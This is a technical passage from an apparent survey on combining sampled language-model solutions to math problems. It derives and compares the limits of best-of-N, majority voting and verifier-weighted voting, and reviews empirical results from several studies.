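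Rakhsha and colleagues use a smoother version. They draw many random subsets of $m$ samples from the original $N$, with replacement, select the highest-scored sample in each subset, and return the most frequent answer among those selected. This also amounts to a vote weighted by rank. With $N=100$ and $m=10$, the top sample is selected in 9.6% of the subsets, the second in 8.7% and the tenth in 4.1%. The method beat best-of-N in 25 of their 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model.

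### Measurements with newer verifiers

False positives don't have to form a separate group, as they do in the invented population. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest score among the correct samples and the highest among the wrong ones. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ scores is roughly

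$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

A higher mean gives a fixed advantage, but the advantage of a larger spread grows with $n$. Correct samples can therefore lead at first and lose later if their scores have a higher mean $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but a smaller spread $\sigma_c<\sigma_w$. The highest wrong score catches up at around

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The number $n^\star$ is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct samples and 1.5 for wrong ones, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong samples is 2 instead, $n^\star$ is about 7.

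To test this, they used reward models from 2025 to score the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. The data covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator, from mathematics and programming benchmarks. The table shows best-of-N accuracy over all pairs and over the subset where drawing more samples eventually lowers accuracy.

| Reward model | All, $N=32$ | All, $N=8{,}192$ | Subset, $N=32$ | Subset, $N=8{,}192$ |
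|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The fall in the subset is expected, since its cases were chosen because they decline. The overall rise is more informative because it shows that, with all four reward models, the problems that gained from more samples outweighed those that lost, even at 8,192 samples. The figures for the largest $N$ need some caution because each draw came from a pool of only 10,000 samples, so the same few top-scored samples would have decided most of the draws for a given problem.

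From the bell-curve theory alone, we would expect more decline than this. In 71% of cases, correct samples had the higher mean score and wrong samples had the larger spread, which is the combination that should eventually cause a fall. Many of the turning points may lie beyond 8,192 samples. Skewed scores may also explain the difference. On GSM8K, the wrong samples' scores were skewed towards low values with all six reward models that Yano and colleagues examined, so much of the spread came from very low scores, which can't help a wrong sample win.

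They also tried to stop sampling before accuracy fell, by estimating $n^\star$ from the scores as they came in. With the smallest Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 samples, this raised accuracy in the declining subset from 3.7% to 7.9%, but overall accuracy stayed at 37.3%. The main benefit was that it used 28% fewer samples.

Those samples came from older generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling*, tested models that write long reasoning before they answer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter PRM as the verifier, best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 fell from 94.8% with 8 samples to 94.0% with 64, a loss of four problems. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on GSM8K and from 70.0% to 80.0% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of three problems. These results show little sign of decline,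 but 64 samples are too few to rule it out. A false positive that appears once in 1,000 samples would appear in only 6% of sets of 64.

### A verifier that kept improving

The highest-scored sample doesn't always get worse as more are drawn, and the clearest counterexample comes from Lightman and colleagues. With their PRM, best-of-N beat majority voting at every number of samples they tried, and the gap widened as they drew more. At 1,860 samples per problem, best-of-N solved 78.2% of the MATH test problems, while majority voting solved 69.6%. Weighting the vote by the PRM's scores brought no noticeable improvement over best-of-N, as we would expect if few false positives received the highest scores.

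The way they collected training data probably helped. For most of it, they drew many solutions to each problem, ranked them with their current PRM, and gave human labellers the highest-scored solutions that had wrong final answers. They did this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. So the labellers marked the kind of mistakes that best-of-N would otherwise have picked. The ORM, trained on 100 random samples per problem, did only slightly better than the majority vote. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing convincing mistakes, because the PRM also had step labels from people.

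Accuracy that is still rising at 1,860 samples could also fall later. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at small $N$ doesn't determine accuracy at large $N$. For any number of samples already tried, two verifiers could give almost the same results so far, yet accuracy would eventually fall to zero with one and reach 100% with the other. They saw a milder version of this on one GSM8K question, where several verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. To predict the limiting accuracy, we would need to know how often the very highest-scored samples are correct, and a small draw contains few of them.

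## Why does a weighted vote settle instead of declining?

A single false positive can win under best-of-N, but in a weighted vote it adds at most 1 to its answer's total, while the totals of common answers keep growing with $N$. In the invented population from the previous section, one sample in 1,000 is wrong but scores 0.99. A draw of 5,000 samples contains about five of these false positives, which add up to about 5 points even if they all share an answer, while the correct answer gets about 1,200. With 5,000 samples, best-of-N is right 0.7% of the time, and the weighted vote is almost always right.

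### What the totals converge to

Let $p_a$ be the share of the generator's samples that end in answer $a$, and let $\mu_a$ be the mean score of those samples. A sample adds its score to $a$'s total if it ends in $a$ and adds nothing otherwise, so on average it adds $p_a\mu_a$. The samples are independent, so the law of large numbers applies, and the average contribution approaches its expected value:

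$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(a_i=a)\,r_i\;\longrightarrow\;p_a\,\mu_a .$$

Dividing every total by $N$ doesn't change which one is largest. As $N$ grows, the weighted vote therefore settles on the answer with the largest product of frequency and mean score. These are the products for the invented population:

| Final answer | Frequency | Mean score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
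| one shared wrong answer | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.158 |
| scattered wrong answers, all together | 0.149 | 0.35 | 0.052 |
| false positives | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The correct answer wins the weighted vote by a wide margin. A plain majority vote, which picks the most common answer, would choose the shared wrong answer. Drawing twice as many samples doubles the number of false positives, but it also doubles every other group, so the false positives' share of the vote stays the same.

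The same argument works for any fixed rule that turns a score $r$ into a weight $w(r)$, with the mean of $w(r)$ replacing the mean score. If we raise the scores to a power $\alpha$, the correct answer has the largest product for every $\alpha$ from about 0.2 to about 30. At higher powers, the false positives win even though they are rare, because a score of 0.9 then gets much less weight than a score of 0.99.

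The limit also depends on how the wrong samples divide among answers. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course*, shows this for the majority vote. Suppose 40% of samples are correct. If the other 60% share one answer, accuracy tends to zero as votes accumulate, and if they split evenly between two answers, it tends to 100%. With a weighted vote, good scores make the first situation less dangerous. With the mean scores in the table, the correct answer beats a single rival that has all the remaining samples if its frequency is above

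$$\frac{0.35}{0.60+0.35}\approx 37\%,$$

where a majority vote would need 50%.

### The theorems of Wu and colleagues

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved the result for a whole dataset. They assume a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length, so that the number of possible answers is finite. Let $\pi(r,y\mid x)$ be the probability that the generator answers problem $x$ with reasoning $r$ and final answer $y$, and let $\rho(x,r,y)$ be the verifier's score for that solution. For problems $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, their Theorem 2 gives the limit accuracy of the weighted vote as

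$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1\Big[\,y_i=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{r}\pi(r,y\mid x_i)\,\rho(x_i,r,y)\Big].$$

The inner sum covers every piece of reasoning that can lead to $y$, and it equals $p_y\mu_y$. So the limit accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct answer has the largest $p_y\mu_y$. Theorem 1 is the same result for the majority vote, without the scores.

Both theorems also show that the expected accuracy with $N$ samples differs from the limit by at most a constant times $c^{-N}$, for some $c>1$. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially, and once it is small, more samples from the same generator help little. To raise the limit, we have to change the verifier or the distribution the solutions come from. Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to search for good reasoning paths instead of only sampling them.

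Expected accuracy may approach its limit from above or below, because the proof bounds only the size of the gap. The formula in the theorems subtracts the exponentially small term from the limit, which suggests that accuracy always rises to it.

There is also an unstated condition that the products differ, because the vote never settles between two answers with exactly equal products. Exact ties should be rare with real-valued scores, but near-ties are not, and the closer the tie, the longer the vote takes to settle.

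### How many samples it takes

In the invented population, the contest is between the correct answer and the shared wrong one. Each new sample changes the correct answer's lead by 0.0825 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46. After $N$ samples the average lead is $0.0825N$, while its standard deviation has grown only to $0.46\sqrt N$. If we treat the lead as following a bell curve, the chance that it is positive is

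$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.0825\,N}{0.46\sqrt N}\right)\approx\Phi\big(0.178\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table compares this with best-of-N and with the same approximation for a majority vote.

| $N$ | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 97% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Weighted vote | 84% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
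| Majority vote | 38% | 29% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The weighted vote starts well behind best-of-N and overtakes it at about 70 samples. It needs more samples to determine which of two common answers has the larger product. Best-of-N needs only one correct sample with a score above 0.6, which it nearly always has by 30 samples.

A bound that doesn't rely on the bell curve is easy to derive if the scores lie between 0 and 1. For the correct answer $a$ and a rival $b$, let

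$$X_i=r_i\,\big[\mathbb 1(a_i=a)-\mathbb 1(a_i=b)\big].$$

This is the change that sample $i$ makes to the correct answer's lead over $b$. It always lies between $-1$ and $1$, and its mean is the gap between the products, $D=p_a\mu_a-p_b\mu_b$. The rival can win only if the $X_i$ add up to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, then gives for $D>0$

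$$\Pr(b\text{ beats }a)\le e^{-ND^2/2}.$$

For the majority vote, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives the same bound with the gap between the two highest frequencies in place of $D$. It multiplies the bound by the number of wrong answers to cover all of them. Wu and colleagues prove their theorems in the same way. For the weighted vote, they substitute the score-weighted sums into the proof for the majority vote.

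Multiplying by the number of possible answers is wasteful, since a generator may produce thousands of wrong answers that each appear once. We can instead treat a collection of rare answers as one rival. If their combined total is below the correct answer's, each answer's total must be too. *Best-of-Majority* similarly sorts rare answers into a limited number of bins. In the invented population, the scattered answers together have a product of 0.052, far below 0.24, so their number hardly matters.

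Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, derived bounds that are often much tighter. For the majority vote, they show that an answer with frequency $p_b$ catches one with a higher frequency $p_a$ with probability at most

$$e^{-N(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{p_b})^2}.$$

This bound is never worse than Hoeffding's, and it is far better when both answers are rare. With frequencies of 4% and 1% and 500 samples, it is 0.7%, while Hoeffding's is 80%.

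For summed scores, they assume that the scores of samples ending in answer $k$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. If $p_a\mu_a>p_b\mu_b$, the chance that $b$ reaches $a$'s total is at most

$$\inf_{t>0}\exp\!\Big(Np_a\big(e^{-t\mu_a+t^2\sigma_a^2/2}-1\big)+Np_b\big(e^{t\mu_b+t^2\sigma_b^2/2}-1\big)\Big).$$

The best $t$ has no closed formula, but a computer finds it quickly. The results below are for the invented population, with bell curves of the same means and spreads replacing the evenly distributed scores. The percentages refer to the chance that the shared wrong answer beats the correct one.

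| $N$ | Normal approximation | Bound of Nguyen and colleagues | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 62% | 90% |
| 100 | 4% | 20% | 71% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 3.3% |

To get the chance down to 1%, we would need about 170 samples by the normal approximation, 290 by the bound of Nguyen and colleagues and 1,350 by Hoeffding's. The Hoeffding bound is loose because it uses only the range of the scores, not their spread. But it holds for any scores between 0 and 1, which is useful because real verifier scores often pile up near the ends of that range instead of following a bell curve.

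Like Yano and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues find that in best-of-N with bell-curve scores, the answer whose scores have the largest spread eventually wins, regardless of its frequency or mean score. In a weighted vote, by contrast, the spread of the scores affects how long the vote takes to settle but not which answer it settles on.

In a dataset, the problem with the smallest gap settles last. If a problem has $D=0.01$, the Hoeffding bound doesn't reach 1% until about 92,000 samples. A benchmark of several hundred problems may well contain a few with gaps this small, so accuracy can keep drifting long after most problems have settled.

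For a majority vote between two answers, Liu shows that accuracy with an odd number $M$ of votes is within $e^{-2M\delta^2}$ of its limit if the generator's success rate on every problem is at least $\delta$ away from 50%. If the success rates are spread continuously through 50%, the guaranteed rate is only $1/\sqrt M$, so halving the gap between accuracy and its limit can take four times as many votes. A weighted vote should behave similarly, with near-ties in the products having the same effect as success rates near 50%.

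Near-ties also make the limit hard to predict from small experiments. With 101 votes, a majority vote is right 58% of the time on a problem where 51% of samples are correct, and 42% of the time on one where 49% are. As the number of votes grows, these rates approach 100% and zero. Liu proves that no fixed set of sample sizes is enough to determine the limit without some assumption about problems close to the threshold.

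### Does any useful verifier raise the limit?

Wu and colleagues remark informally that the weighted vote has a higher limit than the majority vote as long as the verifier is "better than random", meaning that it gives correct solutions higher scores on average. In their experiments, the weighted vote consistently did better. Whether this holds in general depends on what the average is taken over.

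Suppose that on every problem the correct answer has a higher mean score than each wrong answer. If it is also the most frequent answer, it has both the larger frequency and the larger mean score, so it has the largest product. The weighted vote therefore keeps every problem that the majority vote would eventually solve. It gains a problem whenever the correct answer $a$ is less frequent than some rival but, for every rival $b$,

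$$\frac{\mu_a}{\mu_b}>\frac{p_b}{p_a}.$$

In the invented population, the ratio of mean scores (1.71) exceeds the ratio of frequencies (1.125), so weighting changes the answer from wrong to right. The weighted limit in this case is therefore at least as high as the unweighted limit, and it is higher only if the scores overturn a wrong majority on at least one problem in the dataset.

An average over the whole dataset isn't enough. Consider two problems, each with one wrong answer (the numbers are invented).

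| Problem | Answer | Frequency | Mean score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| easy | wrong | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| hard | correct | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| hard | wrong | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The verifier looks better than random when the two problems are pooled, with a mean score of 0.71 for correct samples and 0.55 for wrong ones. Much of this gap comes from high scores on the easy problem, where most samples are correct, and that doesn't help the verifier choose among answers to the same problem. As the number of samples grows, the majority vote's accuracy approaches 100%, but the weighted vote's approaches only 50% because it settles on a wrong answer to the hard problem.

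Comparing the mean scores of correct and wrong samples on each problem can also mislead, because the correct answer has to beat the strongest single rival, whose mean score may be well above the average for all wrong samples. Suppose 40% of samples are correct with a mean score of 0.6, 30% share a wrong answer with a mean score of 0.9, and the remaining 30% are scattered wrong answers with a mean score of 0.1. The wrong samples average 0.5, less than the correct ones. But multiplying share by mean score gives 0.27 for the shared wrong answer and 0.24 for the correct one, so the weighted vote picks the wrong answer where an unweighted vote would have picked the correct one.

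We can also ask how accurate the scores must be. Treat the right score as 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error over the generator's samples for one problem. A short calculation (with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality) shows that every wrong answer's product is at most $\varepsilon$, while the correct answer's is at least $p_a-\varepsilon$. The vote is therefore sure to settle on the correct answer if

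$$p_a>2\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this covers every problem that the generator solves more than 20% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the invented population doesn't meet it. The condition still explains why the vote tolerates false positives. A false positive that makes up one sample in 1,000 adds about 0.001 to the average squared error, so its effect on the vote is also small.

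Best-of-N has no such guarantee. *Best-of-Majority* proves that, for a fixed average error $\varepsilon$, best-of-N's expected shortfall from the best answer can grow at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ until it reaches a constant. This can happen because best-of-N's choice depends on the few highest-scored samples, whose errors can be much larger than the average.

The same paper also proves that neither best-of-N nor weighted voting is "scaling-monotonic", meaning that its shortfall becomes as small as we like once the verifier is accurate enough and $N$ is large enough. Weighted voting can fail even when every score is exactly right. However, the proof allows wrong answers to earn partial credit. Suppose 20% of samples give the best answer, worth 1, and 80% share an inferior answer, worth 0.5. Multiplying each share by its score gives 0.2 and 0.4, so the inferior answer wins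 once $N$ is large. In mathematics, where a wrong answer is worth 0, an exact verifier would give it no weight. The result is more relevant to tasks with graded answers, where a mediocre answer can win because it is common.

### Problems on which more votes make things worse

As the number of samples grows, the chance of a correct choice on a single problem approaches either 100% or zero. It approaches zero if a wrong answer has the largest product, and the bounds of Nguyen and colleagues show that this decline is also exponential. A benchmark curve that levels off at 70% is an average over problems of both kinds.

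These movements happen at different speeds, so the average can change direction. Liu gives an example of majority voting between two answers, in which 90% of samples are correct on 70% of the problems and 40% are correct on the rest.

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 101 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 78.5% | about 70.6% | 70% |

The easy problems improve quickly and are nearly finished after five votes. The hard ones are closer to a tie and get worse slowly, so the later changes are mostly losses. With other mixtures, accuracy first falls and then rises. The general rule comes from the effect of adding two votes to $2n+1$ existing ones. On a problem where a sample is correct with probability $q$, accuracy changes by

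$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,\big[q(1-q)\big]^{n+1}(2q-1).$$

The sign depends only on whether $q$ is above or below one half. The power of $q(1-q)$ shrinks more slowly the closer $q$ is to one half, so near-ties determine the late part of the curve.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in practice in *Are More LM Calls All You Need*. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer 500 fact-checking questions with four options each. As the number of samples grew from 2 to 1,000, accuracy under majority voting rose and then fell. It rose on the easy questions, where the correct option was the most common answer, and fell on the hard ones, where it was not. On one hard question, 34% of samples gave the correct answer and 56% gave the same wrong one.

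They also tested a simple weighted vote in which a language model judged each sample and gave it a weight of 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. (If it rejected all of them, they all voted.) Accuracy on the fact-checking questions again rose and then fell. On high-school physics questions it fell and then rose, while the accuracy of the majority vote on the same questions rose and then fell. Filtering changes which questions are hard, because the vote now depends on both how often an answer appears and how often it is accepted, but some questions are still hard. For the weighted vote to choose the correct answer on the question with 34% correct samples, a verifier would have to give that answer a mean score at least 1.65 times that of the common wrong one.

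In a majority vote between two answers, accuracy on any one problem moves in only one direction as samples are added. This isn't true of weighted votes, which Liu notes the classification doesn't cover. In the invented population, scores range from 0.3 to 0.9 for correct samples and from 0.1 to 0.6 for wrong ones. If 30% of samples are correct and the other 70% share one wrong answer, multiplying each answer's share by its mean score gives 0.18 for the correct answer and 0.245 for the wrong one, so the vote eventually fails. But when there are only two samples and they disagree, the higher score decides, and it belongs to the correct answer 85% of the time. Accuracy therefore rises from 30% with one sample to 45% with two, then falls to about 22% with 30 and 8% with 100. An early gain from weighting shows that the scores are informative, but not that they are informative enough to overcome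 a common mistake.

### Estimating the answers of correct solutions

Read as importance sampling, a weighted vote with calibrated scores estimates how often the generator reaches each answer with a correct solution. Dividing each group's total by the sum of all the totals turns these estimates into shares, which converge to

$$\frac{p_a\mu_a}{\sum_b p_b\mu_b}.$$

Fadeeva and colleagues explain what the shares estimate. With $P(y)$ for the generator's probability of writing solution $y$ and $V(y)$ for its calibrated score, as before, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of solutions given that they are correct:

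$$P(y\mid\text{correct})=\frac{P(y)\,V(y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\,V(y')}.$$

On this view, the weighted vote returns the most common answer among correct solutions, while the majority vote returns the most common answer among all solutions.

The shares describe how correct solutions would divide among the answers if any solutions are correct. They don't estimate whether any are, so an answer's share is not the probability that it is right. If 100 samples all give the same answer and the verifier scores each of them 0.5, that answer's share is 100%, even though the scores give each sample only an even chance of being right.

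When a problem has one right answer, samples that give the same answer are all right or all wrong, and the correct samples should all agree. In the invented population, the correct answer gets 53% of the weighted vote, the shared wrong answer gets 35%, and everything else gets 12%. These shares reflect a verifier that can't fully distinguish right from wrong, and drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of them.

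Importance sampling also has two practical weaknesses that carry over to the vote. It can only reweight what the generator produces, as Fadeeva and colleagues point out, so coverage remains the ceiling. It also becomes noisy when a few samples carry most of the weight. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i r_i\big)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2},$$

which equals $N$ when all scores are the same. For 100 samples from the invented population it is about 84, so little is lost. If 95 of the samples scored 0.01 and five scored 0.9, it would be about 7. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on those five samples, and it would take many more draws for the vote to settle.

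## How much accuracy does weighting add on mathematics problems?

In most published comparisons on mathematics, a weighted vote is more accurate than a majority vote or best-of-N over the same samples. In two studies from 2022, it beat the majority vote by 2 to 14 percentage points. With the stronger generators of 2025, the lead is usually below 3 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem contest.

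The table covers five studies with up to 100 samples per problem. Four were mentioned earlier, and the fifth, *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026), used a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it could run on a phone. LiveBench Math is a regularly refreshed set of mathematics problems, and HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for high-school students. A dash means no figure was reported.

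| Study | Generator | Verifier | Benchmark | $N$ | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | davinci | DeBERTa ORM | GSM8K | 100 | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| | text-davinci-002 | DeBERTa ORM | GSM8K | 100 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| | code-davinci-002 | DeBERTa ORM | GSM8K | 100 | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B, prompted | 70B ORM | GSM8K | 96 | 58.5% | – | 72.2% |
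| | 70B, fine-tuned | 70B ORM | GSM8K | 96 | 77.7% | about 84% | 85.2% |
| Montgomery and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.5B ORM | AIME 2024 | 32 | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% |
| | same | same | AIME 2025 | 32 | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| | same | same | LiveBench Math | 32 | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| *Hidden States as Early Signals* | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 7B PRM | AIME 2025 | 64 | 86.7% | – | 87.5% |
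| | same | same | HMMT 2025 | 64 | 65.0% | – | 67.5% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | same | AIME 2025 | 64 | 83.3% | – | 83.3% |
| | same | same | HMMT 2025 | 64 | 70.0% | – | 71.7% |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4-bit | one added output layer | MATH500 | 8 | 77.5% | – | 78.2% |

### The gains of 2022

Li and colleagues report a rise in GSM8K accuracy from 74.4% to 83.2%, but the two figures come from different generators. The 74.4% comes from a majority vote with Google's PaLM-540B, and the 83.2% from a weighted vote with OpenAI's code-davinci-002, using varied prompts with eight worked examples each.

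Their other experiments measure the effects of varied prompts and weighting separately. With code-davinci-002 and 100 samples from a single prompt, majority voting reached 76.7% accuracy. Drawing 20 samples from each of five prompts added 3.3 points, bringing accuracy to 80.0%, and weighting the votes of those samples added another 2.3, bringing it to 82.3%. Weighting helped the two weaker generators more, adding 7.6 points with text-davinci-002 and 9.3 with davinci, while the varied prompts added 3.1 and 2.4.

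With the strongest generator, choosing the sample that the verifier scored highest (best-of-N) was 14 points less accurate than majority voting. Weighting the votes by the same scores still improved on the plain majority vote. The weighted vote is less sensitive than best-of-N to errors among the few highest scores.

When Li and colleagues cut the verifier's training set from 1,000 problems to 250, the weighted vote's accuracy with code-davinci-002 fell by about 2 points, which was most of the small gain from weighting.

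Uesato and colleagues got larger gains on the same benchmark with a much larger verifier. When they prompted their generator with a few worked examples, weighting added 13.7 points of accuracy over the majority vote. After they fine-tuned the generator on the benchmark's training solutions, the gain was 7.5 points. In both cases, weighting removed about a third of the majority vote's errors. With the fine-tuned generator, a PRM trained on human step labels reached 85.9%, slightly better than the ORM's 85.2%.

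Most of that 7.5-point gain came from the verifier rather than from combining its scores with agreement. The weighted vote was only about 1 point more accurate than best-of-N, a difference of roughly 13 of the 1,319 test problems.

The displayed solutions also improved. Among those with the right answer, human raters found a mistake in 11.4% after a majority vote and 4.4% after a weighted vote. The difference probably comes largely from the rule's second stage, which displays the highest-scored sample in the winning group.

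### Generators that reason at length

Montgomery and colleagues compared all three rules on a more recent type of generator that writes long reasoning before its answer. Their main generator was a 32-billion-parameter open model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. They trained the verifier on solutions from ten models, including R1 and smaller models derived from it. They drew 128 samples for each AIME problem and averaged each rule's accuracy over 1,000 random draws of 32 from those samples.

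Weighting added 2.2 points to the majority vote's accuracy on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, but only half a point on LiveBench Math. A single sample was right on 67.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the majority vote added 16.4 points. On the 2025 problems, a single sample got 51.9% and the majority vote added 14.7 points. Best-of-N was less accurate than the majority vote, by 4.3 points in 2024 and 5.8 in 2025.

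The verifier was trained only on mathematics, but it also helped on the science questions of GPQA. A single sample scored 56.9%, the majority vote 63.5%, best-of-N 63.9% and the weighted vote 65.0%.

The 95% intervals are about half a point either way, but they cover only the randomness of drawing 32 samples, not the choice of problems. A gain of 2.2 points on 30 problems is two-thirds of a problem, so a single problem could produce the whole gain if the majority vote got it right in 20% of draws and the weighted vote in 86%. The equal gain on the next year's contest makes luck a less likely explanation, but the two contests together have only 60 problems.

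The weighted vote's lead over the majority vote was larger with fewer samples. On the 2024 AIME, weighting added 3.7 points with four samples, bringing accuracy to 79.7%. Between 2 and 128 samples, the weighted vote and the similar pessimistic rule led the majority vote by 2.2 to 5.6 points. Accuracy with these rules kept rising over that range, though more and more slowly, while best-of-N levelled off early and then declined.

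Extra compute doesn't explain the gain, because the 2% that scoring adds would have paid for less than one extra sample.

Montgomery and colleagues also varied the generator while keeping the verifier fixed. The weighted vote beat the majority vote on the AIME problems with generators of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also stayed ahead when they cut off the generator's reasoning at lengths from zero to about 16,000 tokens and made it answer. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one generator, but they reuse the same problems and the same verifier.

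A verifier that writes out its reasoning can be more accurate, but it leaves less compute for generating samples. On the 2025 AIME, the verifier that writes no reasoning, combined with voting, was 6.1 points more accurate than a reasoning verifier at a total budget of $5\times10^{15}$ operations and 2.5 points more accurate at $10^{16}$. The reasoning verifier was more accurate only above about $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations, slightly more than the compute needed to generate 32 samples.

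### Verifiers that lose on their own

Even a verifier that does worse than the majority vote under best-of-N can improve a vote. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found this with a kind of PRM that needs no step labels. They trained a language model on whole solutions marked right or wrong, and scored a text $y$ by how much more probable it was under this model than under a reference model:

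$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. Since the ratio can be computed for part of a solution, it gives a score for each step. They scored each sample by its lowest step score.

Researchers trained four versions of a verifier with different loss functions and tested them on MATH500, with three generators and 4, 16 or 64 samples. Under best-of-N, the versions trained with cross-entropy loss and with KTO, a method that also learns from single samples marked good or bad, were less accurate than the majority vote. Adding up the scores of samples with the same answer made both versions more accurate than the majority vote.

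The ranking of the verifiers also changed with the selection method. Under best-of-N, the best verifier was trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of a correct and a wrong sample. It averaged 50.4%, against 48.4% for the one trained with cross-entropy. In a weighted vote, the verifier trained with cross-entropy did best. A researcher who picks a verifier by its best-of-N accuracy may therefore pick the wrong one for voting.

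The scale of the scores may be the reason, because it affects a weighted vote but not best-of-N. Cross-entropy training fits each score to the probability that a sample is correct, while training on pairs fixes only the differences between scores. Yuan and colleagues don't test this explanation. They also average the voting results over generators and sample counts, so we can't tell whether the gain holds for every combination.

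With a 70-billion-parameter Llama generator, best-of-N accuracy fell as the number of samples rose from 4 to 64, from 72.6% to 67.2% for the KTO version and from 70.6% to 67.2% for the cross-entropy version. False positives would cause such a decline, and a vote limits how much each one counts, which may be why voting helped.

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained the generator to be its own verifier. During reinforcement learning, a generator produces many solutions that a program marks right or wrong. The researchers also used these marked solutions to train the same model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. They used the probability of "Yes" as each solution's score.

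With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes short solutions, the weighted vote was the most accurate rule on the 2024 AIME with 8 or more samples. The evidence is less clear for a similar model that reasons at length. The paper's main text reports the same trend, but an appendix lists best-of-N as the best rule for this trained verifier.

The results depended on whether the model had been trained to verify. When Sareen and colleagues asked the same question of a generator without that training, best-of-N did much worse than majority or weighted voting, and they named the two voting methods jointly as the best choice. In another test, they used a trained verifier to score samples from the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning, and weighted voting was 5 points more accurate than majority voting.

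Training one model to both solve problems and verify solutions can make it worse at solving. With one reinforcement-learning method, giving more weight to verification raised verification accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered problem-solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With another method, moderate weight on verification improved both. Comparing a jointly trained model with an ordinary one therefore mixes the effect of better scores with the effect of different samples.

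### Small verifiers made for one generator

In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, a general-purpose PRM from Zhang and colleagues added little accuracy to the majority vote. It raised accuracy by 0 to 2.5 points on the two contests. On GPQA Diamond, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points with one generator and lowered it by 0.7 with the other. Each figure is an average over four runs, so each contest figure covers 120 answers, and the 0.8-point gain on AIME 2025 is one extra correct answer.

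The small network that reads the generator's internal values did better.

| Generator | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | +3.3 | +6.7 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +5.8 | +1.4 |

These are gains over the majority vote in percentage points. The researchers trained a separate network for each generator, on 10,000 of that generator's solutions to HMMT problems from 2012 to 2023. The largest gains are on HMMT 2025. The network may have done well because internal values are informative, because it was trained on solutions from the generator it scores, or because it was trained on similar problems. It differs from the PRM in all three ways, so comparing the two doesn't show which explains the gains.

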